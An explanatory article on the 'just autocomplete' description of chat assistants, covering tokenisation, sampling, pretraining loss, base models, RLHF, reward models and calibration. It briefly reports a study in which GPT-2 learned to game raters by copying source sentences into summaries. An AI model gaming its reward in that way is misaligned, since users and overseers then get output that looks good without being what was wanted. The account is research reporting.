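# The "just autocomplete" description of chat assistants

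## What "autocomplete" claims about a chat assistant

People often describe chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude as "just autocomplete", comparing them to the phone and search-box feature that suggests how to finish a half-typed sentence. The comparison has a technical basis. Each assistant contains a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), and developers first train this model to predict the next piece of a text. But people use the phrase to make several different claims, from a fact about how the system produces text to the conclusion that it understands none of it. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

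### How a language model writes

Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. They come from a fixed vocabulary that usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The splits don't necessarily match a word's grammatical parts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which becomes three tokens ("met", "aph" and "ysics") in GPT-4, a model that OpenAI used in ChatGPT. In the older GPT-3, the number 940 was one token and 941 was two.

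Given a string of tokens, the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next. The numbers add up to 1. A separate and much simpler program picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Take "The cat is on the" as the text so far, with made-up probabilities:

1. The model gives "mat" 0.5, "roof" 0.2 and "table" 0.1, and spreads the remaining 0.2 over everything else. The program draws at random in those proportions and happens to get "roof".
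2. The model runs on "The cat is on the roof". A full stop gets 0.4, "of" 0.2, "again" 0.1. The program draws "again".
3. The model runs on "The cat is on the roof again". The full stop now gets 0.7, and the program draws it.
4. On the finished sentence the likeliest token is a marker that means the text is over. The program draws the marker and stops.

Once "roof" is in the text, every later probability depends on it, even though "mat" was the most likely choice. The program can also take the most likely token every time instead of drawing at random, or use a setting called temperature to make unlikely tokens more or less likely to come up. So the popular description that a chatbot "picks the most likely next word" is slightly inaccurate, since a program that draws at random will regularly pick a different one.

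### Where the probabilities come from

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Developers take an enormous body of text, let the model compute its probabilities at each position, and look up how much probability it gave to the token that really came next. The score, which they call the loss, is the average of −log p over all positions, where p is the probability of the true next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Two positions in that sentence, with invented values for p and natural logarithms, are enough to show the arithmetic:

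- after "I really", the true token "like" had p = 0.25, so −log p = 1.39
- after "I really like", the true token "chocolate" had p = 0.05, so −log p = 3.00

The average loss is 2.19. A model that put all its probability on the right token each time would score 0. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. After each batch of text, an automatic procedure shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. If a shift raises the probability of "chocolate" to 0.10, the average loss drops to 1.84. The procedure repeats over a vast number of steps.

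A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining. It continues any text it receives in the style of the document the text seems to come from, which makes it awkward to ask for help. In *LLMs are just predictive text!*, Mills (2026) gives the example of the prompt "I forgot my WiFi password, how do I find it?" The model might continue with router instructions or with an unhelpful forum reply such as "Have you tried remembering harder?" Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, itself writes that pretraining in effect teaches an AI to be "like an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine".

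Post-training is all the later training of the same weights. It can use example answers, human preferences or other rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, rewards answers that people are predicted to prefer. A chat assistant is a post-trained model that a company offers to the public in a conversation format. It normally still writes using the loop above, but post-training changes the probabilities that go into the loop.

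### The phone keyboard

In *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, the opening lesson of an online course about these systems, Bergstrom and West show a photograph of a phone on which someone has typed "Hey can you" and the keyboard offers "please", "send" and "give". They say ChatGPT is vastly more powerful but works on a similar principle. They are right about the interface between text and software, since the keyboard and the language model both take the text so far and rank what could follow.

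The difference is in how much of that text affects the ranking. Mills gave the same sentences to an Android phone and a language model. One sentence described a pet with four legs that woofs and ended "my pet is not a cat it is a". The phone suggested "good", "bit" and "little", while the language model answered "dog". Mills then made up two kinds of Martian pet, squoobledoops with two legs and bonglebloops with three, and asked which kind a two-legged pet most likely was. The phone suggested "lot", "bit" and "little", and the language model answered "squoobledoop".

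This was an informal test of one phone and one unnamed model, and a keyboard with a better model would presumably close some of the gap. The test does at least rule out reading "autocomplete" as the simplest kind of predictive text, a table that counts which words have followed the last one or two. Nobody could scale such a table up into a chat assistant. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a row for every possible context of just five tokens would mean 10^25 rows, almost all of them empty because no one has ever written those five tokens in that order. A language model has to work out probabilities for contexts that never occurred in training, and the Martian pets are a small example of this.

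A keyboard also leaves the writing to the user, who can pick one of its three suggested words or ignore them all while writing a message. A chat assistant picks every word of its reply to the user's message. A base model might well continue the message instead, as a keyboard does.

### Any text has next-token probabilities

It is tempting to think that a system which emits one token after another, each with some probability, must for that reason be a shallow sort of thing. A basic rule of probability stands in the way. For any source of text whatever, the probability of a whole text is a product:

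p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". The formula is the chain rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds wherever the text comes from.

A clerk looks at a barometer every morning and pins up one of three notices: "rain today" on 30% of days, "rain tomorrow" on 20% and "sun today" on 50%. The probability that a notice begins with "rain", p(rain), is 0.5, and the probability that "today" follows "rain", p(today | rain), is 0.6. Multiplying them gives 0.3, the frequency of "rain today". Next-word probabilities like these give the frequency of every notice without any reference to the barometer. A second clerk could choose notices by throwing weighted dice and pin them up in the same proportions, though often on the wrong days.

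Nobody can tell whether the words depend on a barometer or on dice just from knowing that they appear one at a time with certain probabilities. To find out, someone would have to put the barometer reading at the top of the notice board, as part of the text, and see whether the words that follow change with it. A novelist is in the same position as the clerks. She has some chance, however small, of writing any given text, so a next-token distribution exists that describes her exactly.

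Language models routinely assign probabilities to the tokens of human writing. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) ran James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* through Qwen3-14B, an open-weights language model, and added up −log₂ p for every token to get a total in bits. The novel came to 1.87 bits per byte of text. A papal encyclical from May 2026 came to 0.56, so it was far easier for the model to predict. These are the model's probabilities for Joyce's tokens, not Joyce's own, but nobody would take the exercise as a discovery about how Joyce wrote.

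The chain rule does not show that a language model writes as a novelist does, either. The probabilities are only an outsider's description of the novelist's writing, whereas a language model computes them at every step and a program draws from them. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that writes this way never goes back to a token once it is out, so an early mistake stays and can spoil what follows. Unlike a novelist, who can cross out a mistake, the model can only add a correction later in the text.

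### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who calls a chat assistant "just autocomplete" may mean any of the following.

- The *output claim*: the system produces text one token at a time from a probability distribution.
- The *training claim*: developers trained the system by next-token prediction.
- The *function claim*: what the system now does, or is for, is predicting the next token.
- The *"nothing more" claim*: the system therefore does not understand, reason or plan.

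These claims tend to come up together in conversation. Imagine a speaker who says, "It only ever picks the next word, that's what they trained it to do, so when it answers you it's just predicting text, and it hasn't understood a thing you asked." "Only ever picks the next word" is the output claim, which is correct for most assistants. "That's what they trained it to do" is the training claim, which is correct about pretraining but leaves out post-training. With "it's just predicting text", the speaker moves from the system's history to its present job, and the only support for that step is the word "so". "Hasn't understood a thing" is about comprehension, but nothing earlier in the sentence is evidence about that. The steps are easy to miss because each part of the sentence sounds like a rewording of the part before.

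Careful writers also move from a claim about training to a conclusion about reasoning. Bergstrom and West start from "Fundamentally, large language models are autocomplete systems". They then propose that thinking about what the models do helps to explain what they don't do, and finally warn readers not to suppose that the models can reason logically. But in the same lesson they write that if chatbots were merely text prediction systems, they could not simulate conversation so effectively. They credit that ability to RLHF, the second stage of training. By their own account, then, the training claim is incomplete for the systems their readers use, but they leave their conclusion about reasoning unchanged.

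The models may be unable to reason, but describing them as autocomplete does not establish that. Millière and Buckner call it the Redescription Fallacy to argue that a system lacks some mental capacity because its operations can be described in humbler terms, such as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. By that logic, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is a collection of firing neurons. The argument works only with added evidence that a system of the humble kind cannot have the capacity in question. Pointing out the fallacy does not show that the models can reason.

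### Models that do not write one token at a time

Even the output claim has exceptions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models (2026)* describes most large language models as writing left to right, one token at a time, but adds that diffusion models, another type, now handle production workloads. Kuleshov and colleagues list several releases, including Inception's Mercury 2, NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion and a diffusion version of Google's Gemma.

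*DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes how the Gemma version starts with a block of 256 random tokens. At each step, the model computes probabilities for all 256 positions at once, using the tokens on both sides of each position, and replaces many of the tokens together. After about 12 steps on average, the block is readable text. The program then adds it to the conversation and starts on the next block. Unlike an ordinary model, this one can revise a token it placed a few steps earlier. However, tokens chosen in the same step may not fit together. Kuleshov and colleagues give "she sell" as an example. The model still chooses tokens from probability distributions, so only the "one at a time" half of the output claim is wrong here.

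DiffusionGemma's origin matters more to the argument than its speed. Google's team took the finished weights of an ordinary Gemma 4 model, already post-trained, and trained them further on less than a tenth as many tokens as the original training had used. The result is somewhat weaker than the original model, but it can still write out its reasoning before answering and work with images and long documents. It can also still write one token at a time, with only a minor loss of performance, so the same weights can answer the same question by either procedure. If the "nothing more" claim rests on a chatbot writing token by token, it applies to DiffusionGemma only when the model is set to write that way, and not in its usual mode.

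## 2019 to 2021: models that only continued text

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. According to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI trained it "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text and gave the main model no other training. GPT-2 was therefore a base model, with 1.5 billion weights. The original GPT-3, which followed in May 2020, was also a base model, with 175 billion weights. The claim that a model was trained only to predict the next word is true of both, and "autocomplete" is a fair description of how people used them.

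### Demos that finished the user's text

In 2019 anyone could try a version of GPT-2 on a web page. Adam King built one called Talk to Transformer (a transformer is the type of neural network behind GPT-2). Product Hunt's *Talk to Transformer* listing gives its tagline as "See how a modern neural network completes your text." Hugging Face's *Write With Transformer* offered suggestions like a phone keyboard's, but longer. The user wrote a document in the browser, pressed Tab for a suggestion, and accepted it with Enter or dismissed it with Escape. The site's word for this was "auto-completes".

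The news site VentureBeat had access on the day of the announcement and typed in "John woke up this morning feeling very hungry." The model continued the story as a restaurant review. The text described a restaurant that was open through July while the rest of the business had closed for Thanksgiving, followed by praise for the salad and the potatoes. OpenAI warned that it took a few tries to get a good sample. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects that were common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

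In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a half-size version of GPT-2 the false sentence "Vaccines have been shown to cause autism." After several runs, she got a fluent passage that supported the sentence, added a claim about infant deaths, and ended with links to two real scientific papers on unrelated subjects. GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages, and pages that open with that sentence tend to support it.

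### Asking a base model a question

The clearest demonstration is in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), for which Kelsey Piper, a journalist who objects to people calling today's assistants next-word predictors, installed the GPT-2 base model on her laptop. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", the model continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year" and did not name anyone. Its output also included an unmatched closing bracket and a claim that the man was elected to Congress in 1887.

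This is historically false, since Rutherford B. Hayes was president in 1880 and served out his term, and no president resigned before Richard Nixon in 1974. But the stray bracket suggests that the model was continuing something like a history book, where "who was the president in 1880" could easily be part of an aside about somebody the author has just mentioned. Piper had typed no capital letter or question mark, so nothing in the prompt ruled that out.

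She then tried the same words followed by "answer in iambic pentameter". A chat assistant would attempt a poem, but GPT-2 continued the instruction like any other text, producing prose about a Mrs. Taylor who "buried the old question among the old documents".

Piper notes that this is a very weak text predictor, since her laptop could not run a really good one. Her first example therefore mixes two failures. The model did not treat the words as a question, which is typical of a base model, and it got the history wrong, which a larger base model would do less often. Even with proper punctuation, a model did not always respond to a question. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) gave a GPT-2 demo a plea for help from someone who was being chased by a bear and had only a few sticks. The plea ended "What should I do?" and the demo returned "You're not going to get away with this!"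 That is a plausible next line for an adventure story, but it does not answer the question.

### How people got answers out of GPT-3

To get an answer from such a model, users wrote a text that would most likely continue with it. For Piper's question, a user could type "US president in 1862: Abraham Lincoln. US president in 1870: Ulysses S. Grant. US president in 1880:". A list like that almost always continues with a name, and a model that had learned enough American history would give "Rutherford" a high probability. The model was still continuing a document, but the user had chosen one whose continuation would be useful.

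*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested this method on GPT-3 without changing any of the model's weights. The prompt contained an instruction, an instruction with one solved example, or as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with the instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. GPT-2 had earlier scored only 4% on a different question set, Natural Questions. So a base model could answer questions quite well if someone wrote a suitable prompt. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether the examples taught GPT-3 a new task or only helped it recognise one from its training text, and they suspected that the answer varied by task.

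OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020 through an API, a service that lets other people's software send text to the model. Much like the descriptions that accompanied the hobby demos, OpenAI's announcement said that for any prompt the API would "return a text completion, attempting to match the pattern you gave it" (OpenAI, 2020).

These models handled a conversation as another text to continue. In *This is the OpenAI API* (2020), a blogger with early access wrote the first lines of a chat, including the bot's opening line, which introduced it as the god of the internet. The model continued in character, and the bot was soon demanding worship. The model was continuing a two-part script that the blogger had started, although the result looked like a chatbot. A base model will usually write the human's next line as well, unless something stops it at the end of the bot's line.

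### Prediction as forecasting

A base model "predicts" in much the same sense as a weather forecaster does. The pretraining text already exists, so the actual next word shows how good each forecast was.

Researchers often report the result as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss when the loss is measured with natural logarithms. The "I really like chocolate" example had an average loss of 2.19, so its perplexity is about 8.9. A forecaster choosing among 8.9 equally likely tokens each time would get the same score. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6 on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a single word from a broad context. The previous best was 99.

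No such score is possible for the Mrs. Taylor passage, because there is no original to compare it with. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) complain that people confuse two procedures called next-token prediction. During training, the model always gets the true text so far, and the training program scores its probabilities against the true next token. When the model generates text, it gets its own earlier output, and there is no true next token. Its probabilities are still forecasts, roughly of how a document with this beginning would continue, but nobody can check them one by one.

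A reader can still check whether the generated text is true, but that doesn't show how well the model predicted. Mitchell's vaccine passage was dangerously false, yet it may have been an excellent prediction of how an anti-vaccine web page continues. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, so it rewards truth only to the extent that the people who wrote the training text were telling the truth.

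### People at the same task

Humans find it hard to predict text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 players read ordinary web text and guess each next token before seeing it. The players averaged 29% accuracy over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same dataset, and a model with only 125 million weights beat every player. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took around five hours, all scored between 26% and 32%.

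Part of the gap may come from the format, because the players had not studied how the software cuts words into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They aren't sure how much of the reduction is due to token-splitting, because the filter also removed many rare names, whose frequencies models estimate better than people do.

The models learn to assign a probability to every token, not just to guess the top one, so a second experiment asked people for probabilities. They saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one real and one from a small GPT-2, and said how likely each was to be the real one. The estimated human perplexity was worse than the small GPT-2's. This is weaker evidence than the guessing game, because it rests on only 120 passages, some players found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at putting numbers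 on their own uncertainty.

Yet people wrote far more coherently than GPT-2 did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to account for all the plausible ones, including details of spelling, formatting and rare names that don't affect whether a text makes sense. Prediction and writing are separate skills, and a small model in 2019 could predict text better than humans while writing much worse than they did.

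### Early critics of GPT-3

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (MIT Technology Review, August 2020) that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. In one of their prompts, a person with a cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." Another prompt described a lawyer with stained trousers, and GPT-3's continuation had the lawyer wear a bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis acknowledged that their sample was small. OpenAI had not given them access to the model, so a colleague ran the prompts for them.

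Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more". Its prediction of death in the juice example is poor evidence for that. When a storyteller mentions that someone can't smell their drink, the drink is usually poisoned, so death is a reasonable prediction of how the story continues, even for a system that has learned that grape juice is harmless. They also report that GPT-3 answered correctly when they rewrote the prompt as a quiz about dangerous mixtures, but that isn't strong evidence of knowledge either, since the quiz had two options and guessing would be right half the time. Their better point is that users can't know in advance which wording will work. That was a good reason not to take GPT-3's advice, however much it understood.

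Writers were already comparing language models to autocomplete. Raphaël Millière, who later helped to name the Redescription Fallacy, wrote in Nautilus' *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020) that "on the surface" GPT-3 resembled "a supercharged version of the autocomplete feature on your smartphone". He immediately added that its abilities went far beyond any phone's, listing translation, analogies and some arithmetic. He called GPT-3 a "bullshit engine", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech without regard for truth, but thought it might have "acquired its own form of semantic competence". He therefore accepted the comparison without making the "nothing more" claim. Shorter versions of the comparison left out such reservations. Language Hat's *Babel* quotes a 2021 essay by Meghan O'Gieblyn in which a friend in the industry calls GPT-3 "autocomplete on crack".

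### Parrots and predictors

"Stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), and people now often use it to mean "next-word predictor". Most of the paper is about whether language models can be too big, beginning with their energy use and financial cost. Bender and colleagues object that people who see little benefit from the models may suffer most from climate change, and give the example of the Maldives, whose language, Dhivehi, has no large models of its own. They then argue that huge collections of web text over-represent the views of people who are already dominant online, and that developers who collect more than they can document don't know what their data contains. They see a further risk in readers mistaking the output for meaningful speech. The objections about energy, cost and data don't depend on the parrot comparison.

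Bender and Koller make the claim about meaning most fully in the earlier paper. They define meaning as a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, which is normally about something outside language. They imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it predicts one islander's replies "with great accuracy". Then it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. The octopus can manage small talk, but it has never seen a rope or a coconut and can't tell which things the words refer to. When the other islander needs a weapon against a bear, the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

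Whether or not that argument succeeds, "parrot" and "next-token predictor" are different descriptions. Calling a system a parrot implies that it has no access to meaning, while "next-token predictor" names a task without specifying how the system does it. The octopus predicts well and, by stipulation, has no access to meaning. The 60 people in the guessing game also predicted tokens, though less well, and they understood what they were reading. Bender and colleagues also apply the parrot description to BERT, a Google model that doesn't predict the next token but learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. Evidence that a system predicts the next token therefore doesn't show that it is a parrot without a further argument, such as the octopus, about what a system can learn from text alone.

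GPT-3's developers also had practical doubts about prediction. Brown and colleagues noted that pretraining gives every token equal weight, regardless of its importance. They thought a useful system, such as a virtual assistant, might be better understood as taking "goal-directed actions" than as only making predictions. Their suggested remedies included learning the training objective from humans and further training by reinforcement learning.

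## 2019 to 2022: how human feedback changed the training objective

When Brown and colleagues suggested learning the training objective from humans, OpenAI had already tried it on GPT-2. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues wanted the model to continue book passages in a cheerful style. They showed people a passage with four continuations and asked them to pick the best. About 5,000 such choices were enough to train a second model to predict which continuation people would pick. They then adjusted GPT-2's weights so that it produced continuations that the second model scored highly.

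In one passage from a book, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. Before the extra training, one of GPT-2's continuations was "Hello, can I help you?" Afterwards, one continuation had the constable stand up and smile, "obviously pleased to see them". The second is probably a worse guess at what the book's author wrote next, but the raters preferred cheerful continuations like it. They chose the tuned model's continuations over the original model's in 88% of comparisons, and in 86% when Ziegler and colleagues repeated the experiment with vivid description as the target.

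Training on summaries went less well. After training on 60,000 human choices, GPT-2 mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters had mainly checked for copying, which is a fast way to make sure that a summary is accurate. The model had learned to produce what the raters chose, but their choices didn't match what the researchers meant by a good summary. In 2020, Stiennon led further work on summaries at OpenAI, with raters now comparing two at a time.

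### From example answers to a reward model

InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in March 2022, extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) justifies this on the grounds that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". In one of its examples, a user asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 replies with three more story requests. That is a sensible prediction of how a web page would continue, since a page with one writing exercise probably has several.

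OpenAI first had about 40 contractors write good replies to a range of prompts, then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such replies. This stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same loss as pretraining. The blog post *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word* (Dalvi, 2025) explains that the main difference is that developers usually score the model only on the tokens of the answer, not those of the prompt. A model that gets no training beyond this stage is still trained purely by next-token prediction, though partly on text written for the purpose.

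Even at this stage, OpenAI accepted worse prediction of the contractors' words to get a better assistant. After one pass through the examples, the model's loss on examples it had not seen began to rise. Ouyang and colleagues continued training for 16 passes anyway, because human ratings of the answers kept going up.

Next came the ranked answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the model wrote between four and nine answers and a contractor put them in order. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single score, r. For each pair of answers in a ranking, where the contractor preferred answer w to answer l, the loss is

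loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a person will prefer w. If both answers get the same score, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer is 3 points ahead, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05, but if it is 3 points behind, the loss is 3.05. Training on many pairs raises the scores of answers like those the contractors preferred, relative to the scores of answers like those they rejected. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

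The reward model is also a predictor, but it predicts which of two finished answers a person will prefer. In one test, it correctly predicted 72.4% of preferences from the contractors who had supplied its training data and 69.6% from contractors it had no data from. There wasn't much room to do better, since two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time.

Reinforcement learning was the last stage. The training program drew one of about 31,000 prompts, the model wrote a complete answer, and the reward model scored it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the model wrote the answer itself, its reward did not depend on matching the next token in an existing document.

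### The objective and its optimum

Maximising the reward alone would ruin the model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the average reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the single best-scoring text. Models that developers train this way tend to become repetitive and less fluent. Ziegler and colleagues, and later Ouyang and colleagues, therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a given prompt, training maximises

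E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, p)

Here p(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, π(y) is the probability that the tuned model gives it, and E[r(y)] is the average reward of answers drawn from the tuned model. KL(π, p), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/p(y)) over the same answers. It is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the tuned model produces more answers to which the starting model gives low probability. β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given divergence.

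The best possible π has a simple form, which Ziegler and colleagues already used in 2019:

π*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solve this formula for r(y), put the result into the objective, and the objective becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the objective reaches its maximum at π*.

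As an example, take a base model that treats "Who was president in 1880?" as a line from a history worksheet. It continues with more questions with probability 0.6, with "Rutherford B. Hayes" with probability 0.1, and with a page reference with probability 0.3. Suppose for simplicity that no other continuation is possible. The reward model gives 3 points to the answer and 0 to the other two, so it expects people to prefer the answer to either alternative 95% of the time. With β = 1, each probability gets multiplied by e^r:

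- more questions: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6
- "Rutherford B. Hayes": 0.1 × 20.09 = 2.01
- page reference: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

The total, Z, is 2.91, and dividing by it gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The model will now answer the question about two times in three.

The optimal model scores 1.07 on the objective, an average reward of 2.07 minus a penalty of 1.00, compared with 0.30 for the original model, which has no penalty. A model that always answered "Rutherford B. Hayes" would score 0.70, a reward of 3 minus a penalty of log 10, or 2.30.

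Now score both models as forecasters of the original text, assuming that the base model was exactly right about how such documents continue. Its average loss is 0.90 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones). The tuned model's is 1.67, mostly because it gives too little probability to further questions, which are what usually comes next. So it forecasts text worse and answers questions better. How far this goes depends on β:

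| | Base model | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More questions | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.0003 |
| "Rutherford B. Hayes" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.9996 |
| Page reference | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Loss on the original text, in nats | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.67 | 7.60 |

The tuned model's 0.69 is how often the system will answer "Rutherford B. Hayes". It doesn't estimate how often documents continue with that name, for which the right figure is 0.1, or how likely Hayes is to be the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives the probability of each action is called a policy, and for a language model each token is an action. Dalvi compares this to a chess program such as AlphaZero, which also produces a probability for every possible move. Those probabilities determine what the program plays and are not judged by how well they forecast other people's games.

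InstructGPT's full training objective had a third term, ordinary next-token prediction on the original pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translating French into English, and it reduced the decline. Dalvi notes that only this term directly trains the model to predict text, though the KL penalty arguably does so indirectly by keeping the model close to one that learned by prediction. The claim that the model was trained to predict text is therefore incomplete for InstructGPT, but it remained partly true up to the last step of training. Dalvi also writes that the models themselves try to maximise reward, which doesn't follow. He infers a model's goal from its training formula, as people do when they call a chat assistant autocomplete.

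### InstructGPT against GPT-3

The contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time (plus or minus 3 points). That comparison is a little unfair to GPT-3, because a user who knew how to prompt a base model would have got better answers from it. Two of the researchers therefore spent an hour each looking for the best text to put before every request to GPT-3. With the best text they found, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. An InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights also did better than GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

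The test prompts also favoured InstructGPT, since most came from customers who were using an earlier version of it. But the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences to those who had. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

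People's preferences don't always favour the best answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 wrote that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in, because pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT wrote that there is "no way to accurately predict" the outcome and listed factors such as the pumpkin's material. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would very likely explode. They suspected the model hedged because they had told the contractors to reward humility.

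This training took much less computing than pretraining. Reinforcement learning for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Nearly all the computing behind InstructGPT therefore went into next-token prediction. The share of computing is a poor guide to how much each stage affects the answers, though, because the stages after pretraining improved the contractors' ratings more than making the model 100 times larger did.

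OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. For the first stage, for example, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The public has therefore never used ChatGPT as a base model.

### Forecasting after post-training

The rise in text loss in the worked example also occurs in real models. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that models become worse at predicting the next token of arbitrary documents after RLHF. They propose that a tuned model concentrates its probability on certain stretches of wording, which recur across its different answers to the same prompt. These stretches would help it keep a long answer coherent, but most documents don't contain them, so the model predicts those documents less well.

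Opinion surveys are another good test of forecasting because their questions have no correct answer, only a share of people who choose each option. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of the Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. At every size, the base model's probabilities were closer than the post-trained model's to the share of people who chose each option. But the largest base model was hardly better than spreading its probability evenly, possibly because it was reacting to the order in which the options appeared.

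OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides a third kind of evidence. It reports that the base model was highly calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions, meaning that options it gave a 70% chance of being right, for example, were right about 70% of the time. According to the report, post-training "hurts calibration significantly", so the model's probabilities became less reliable as estimates of whether an answer was right. But the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams.

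Pretraining and training on reward treat confidence differently. Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, option A is right with probability 0.7 and option B with probability 0.3. The pretraining loss is lowest, averaging 0.61, if the model assigns those probabilities. Assigning 0.99 to A would raise the average to 1.39, because the loss is heavy in the 30% of cases where B is right. But if the model gets one point for each correct answer, it averages 0.70 points by always choosing A and 0.58 by choosing A only 70% of the time. Training on reward therefore pushes the model to put all its probability on its best guess, and only the KL penalty counteracts this.

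In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' confidence matched their accuracy on open questions, where the same answer can take many forms. They drew 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group was right. Over 650 tests, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion weights. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

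Their explanation is that pretraining removes errors that are easy to fix. If a model is 70% confident on one kind of question but right only 60% of the time, it can lower its loss by being slightly less confident on those questions. After extensive pretraining, a model should already have made corrections this simple, but reward training doesn't guarantee them.

They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and that fine-tuned version after direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The third was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Fine-tuning on example answers uses the same loss as pretraining, so this suggests that the change of objective did the damage rather than learning to chat, though they tested only one family of models.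 Poor calibration isn't a reliable sign of reward training, because base models also became poorly calibrated on mathematics problems when they wrote out their reasoning first. In those cases they were usually underconfident.

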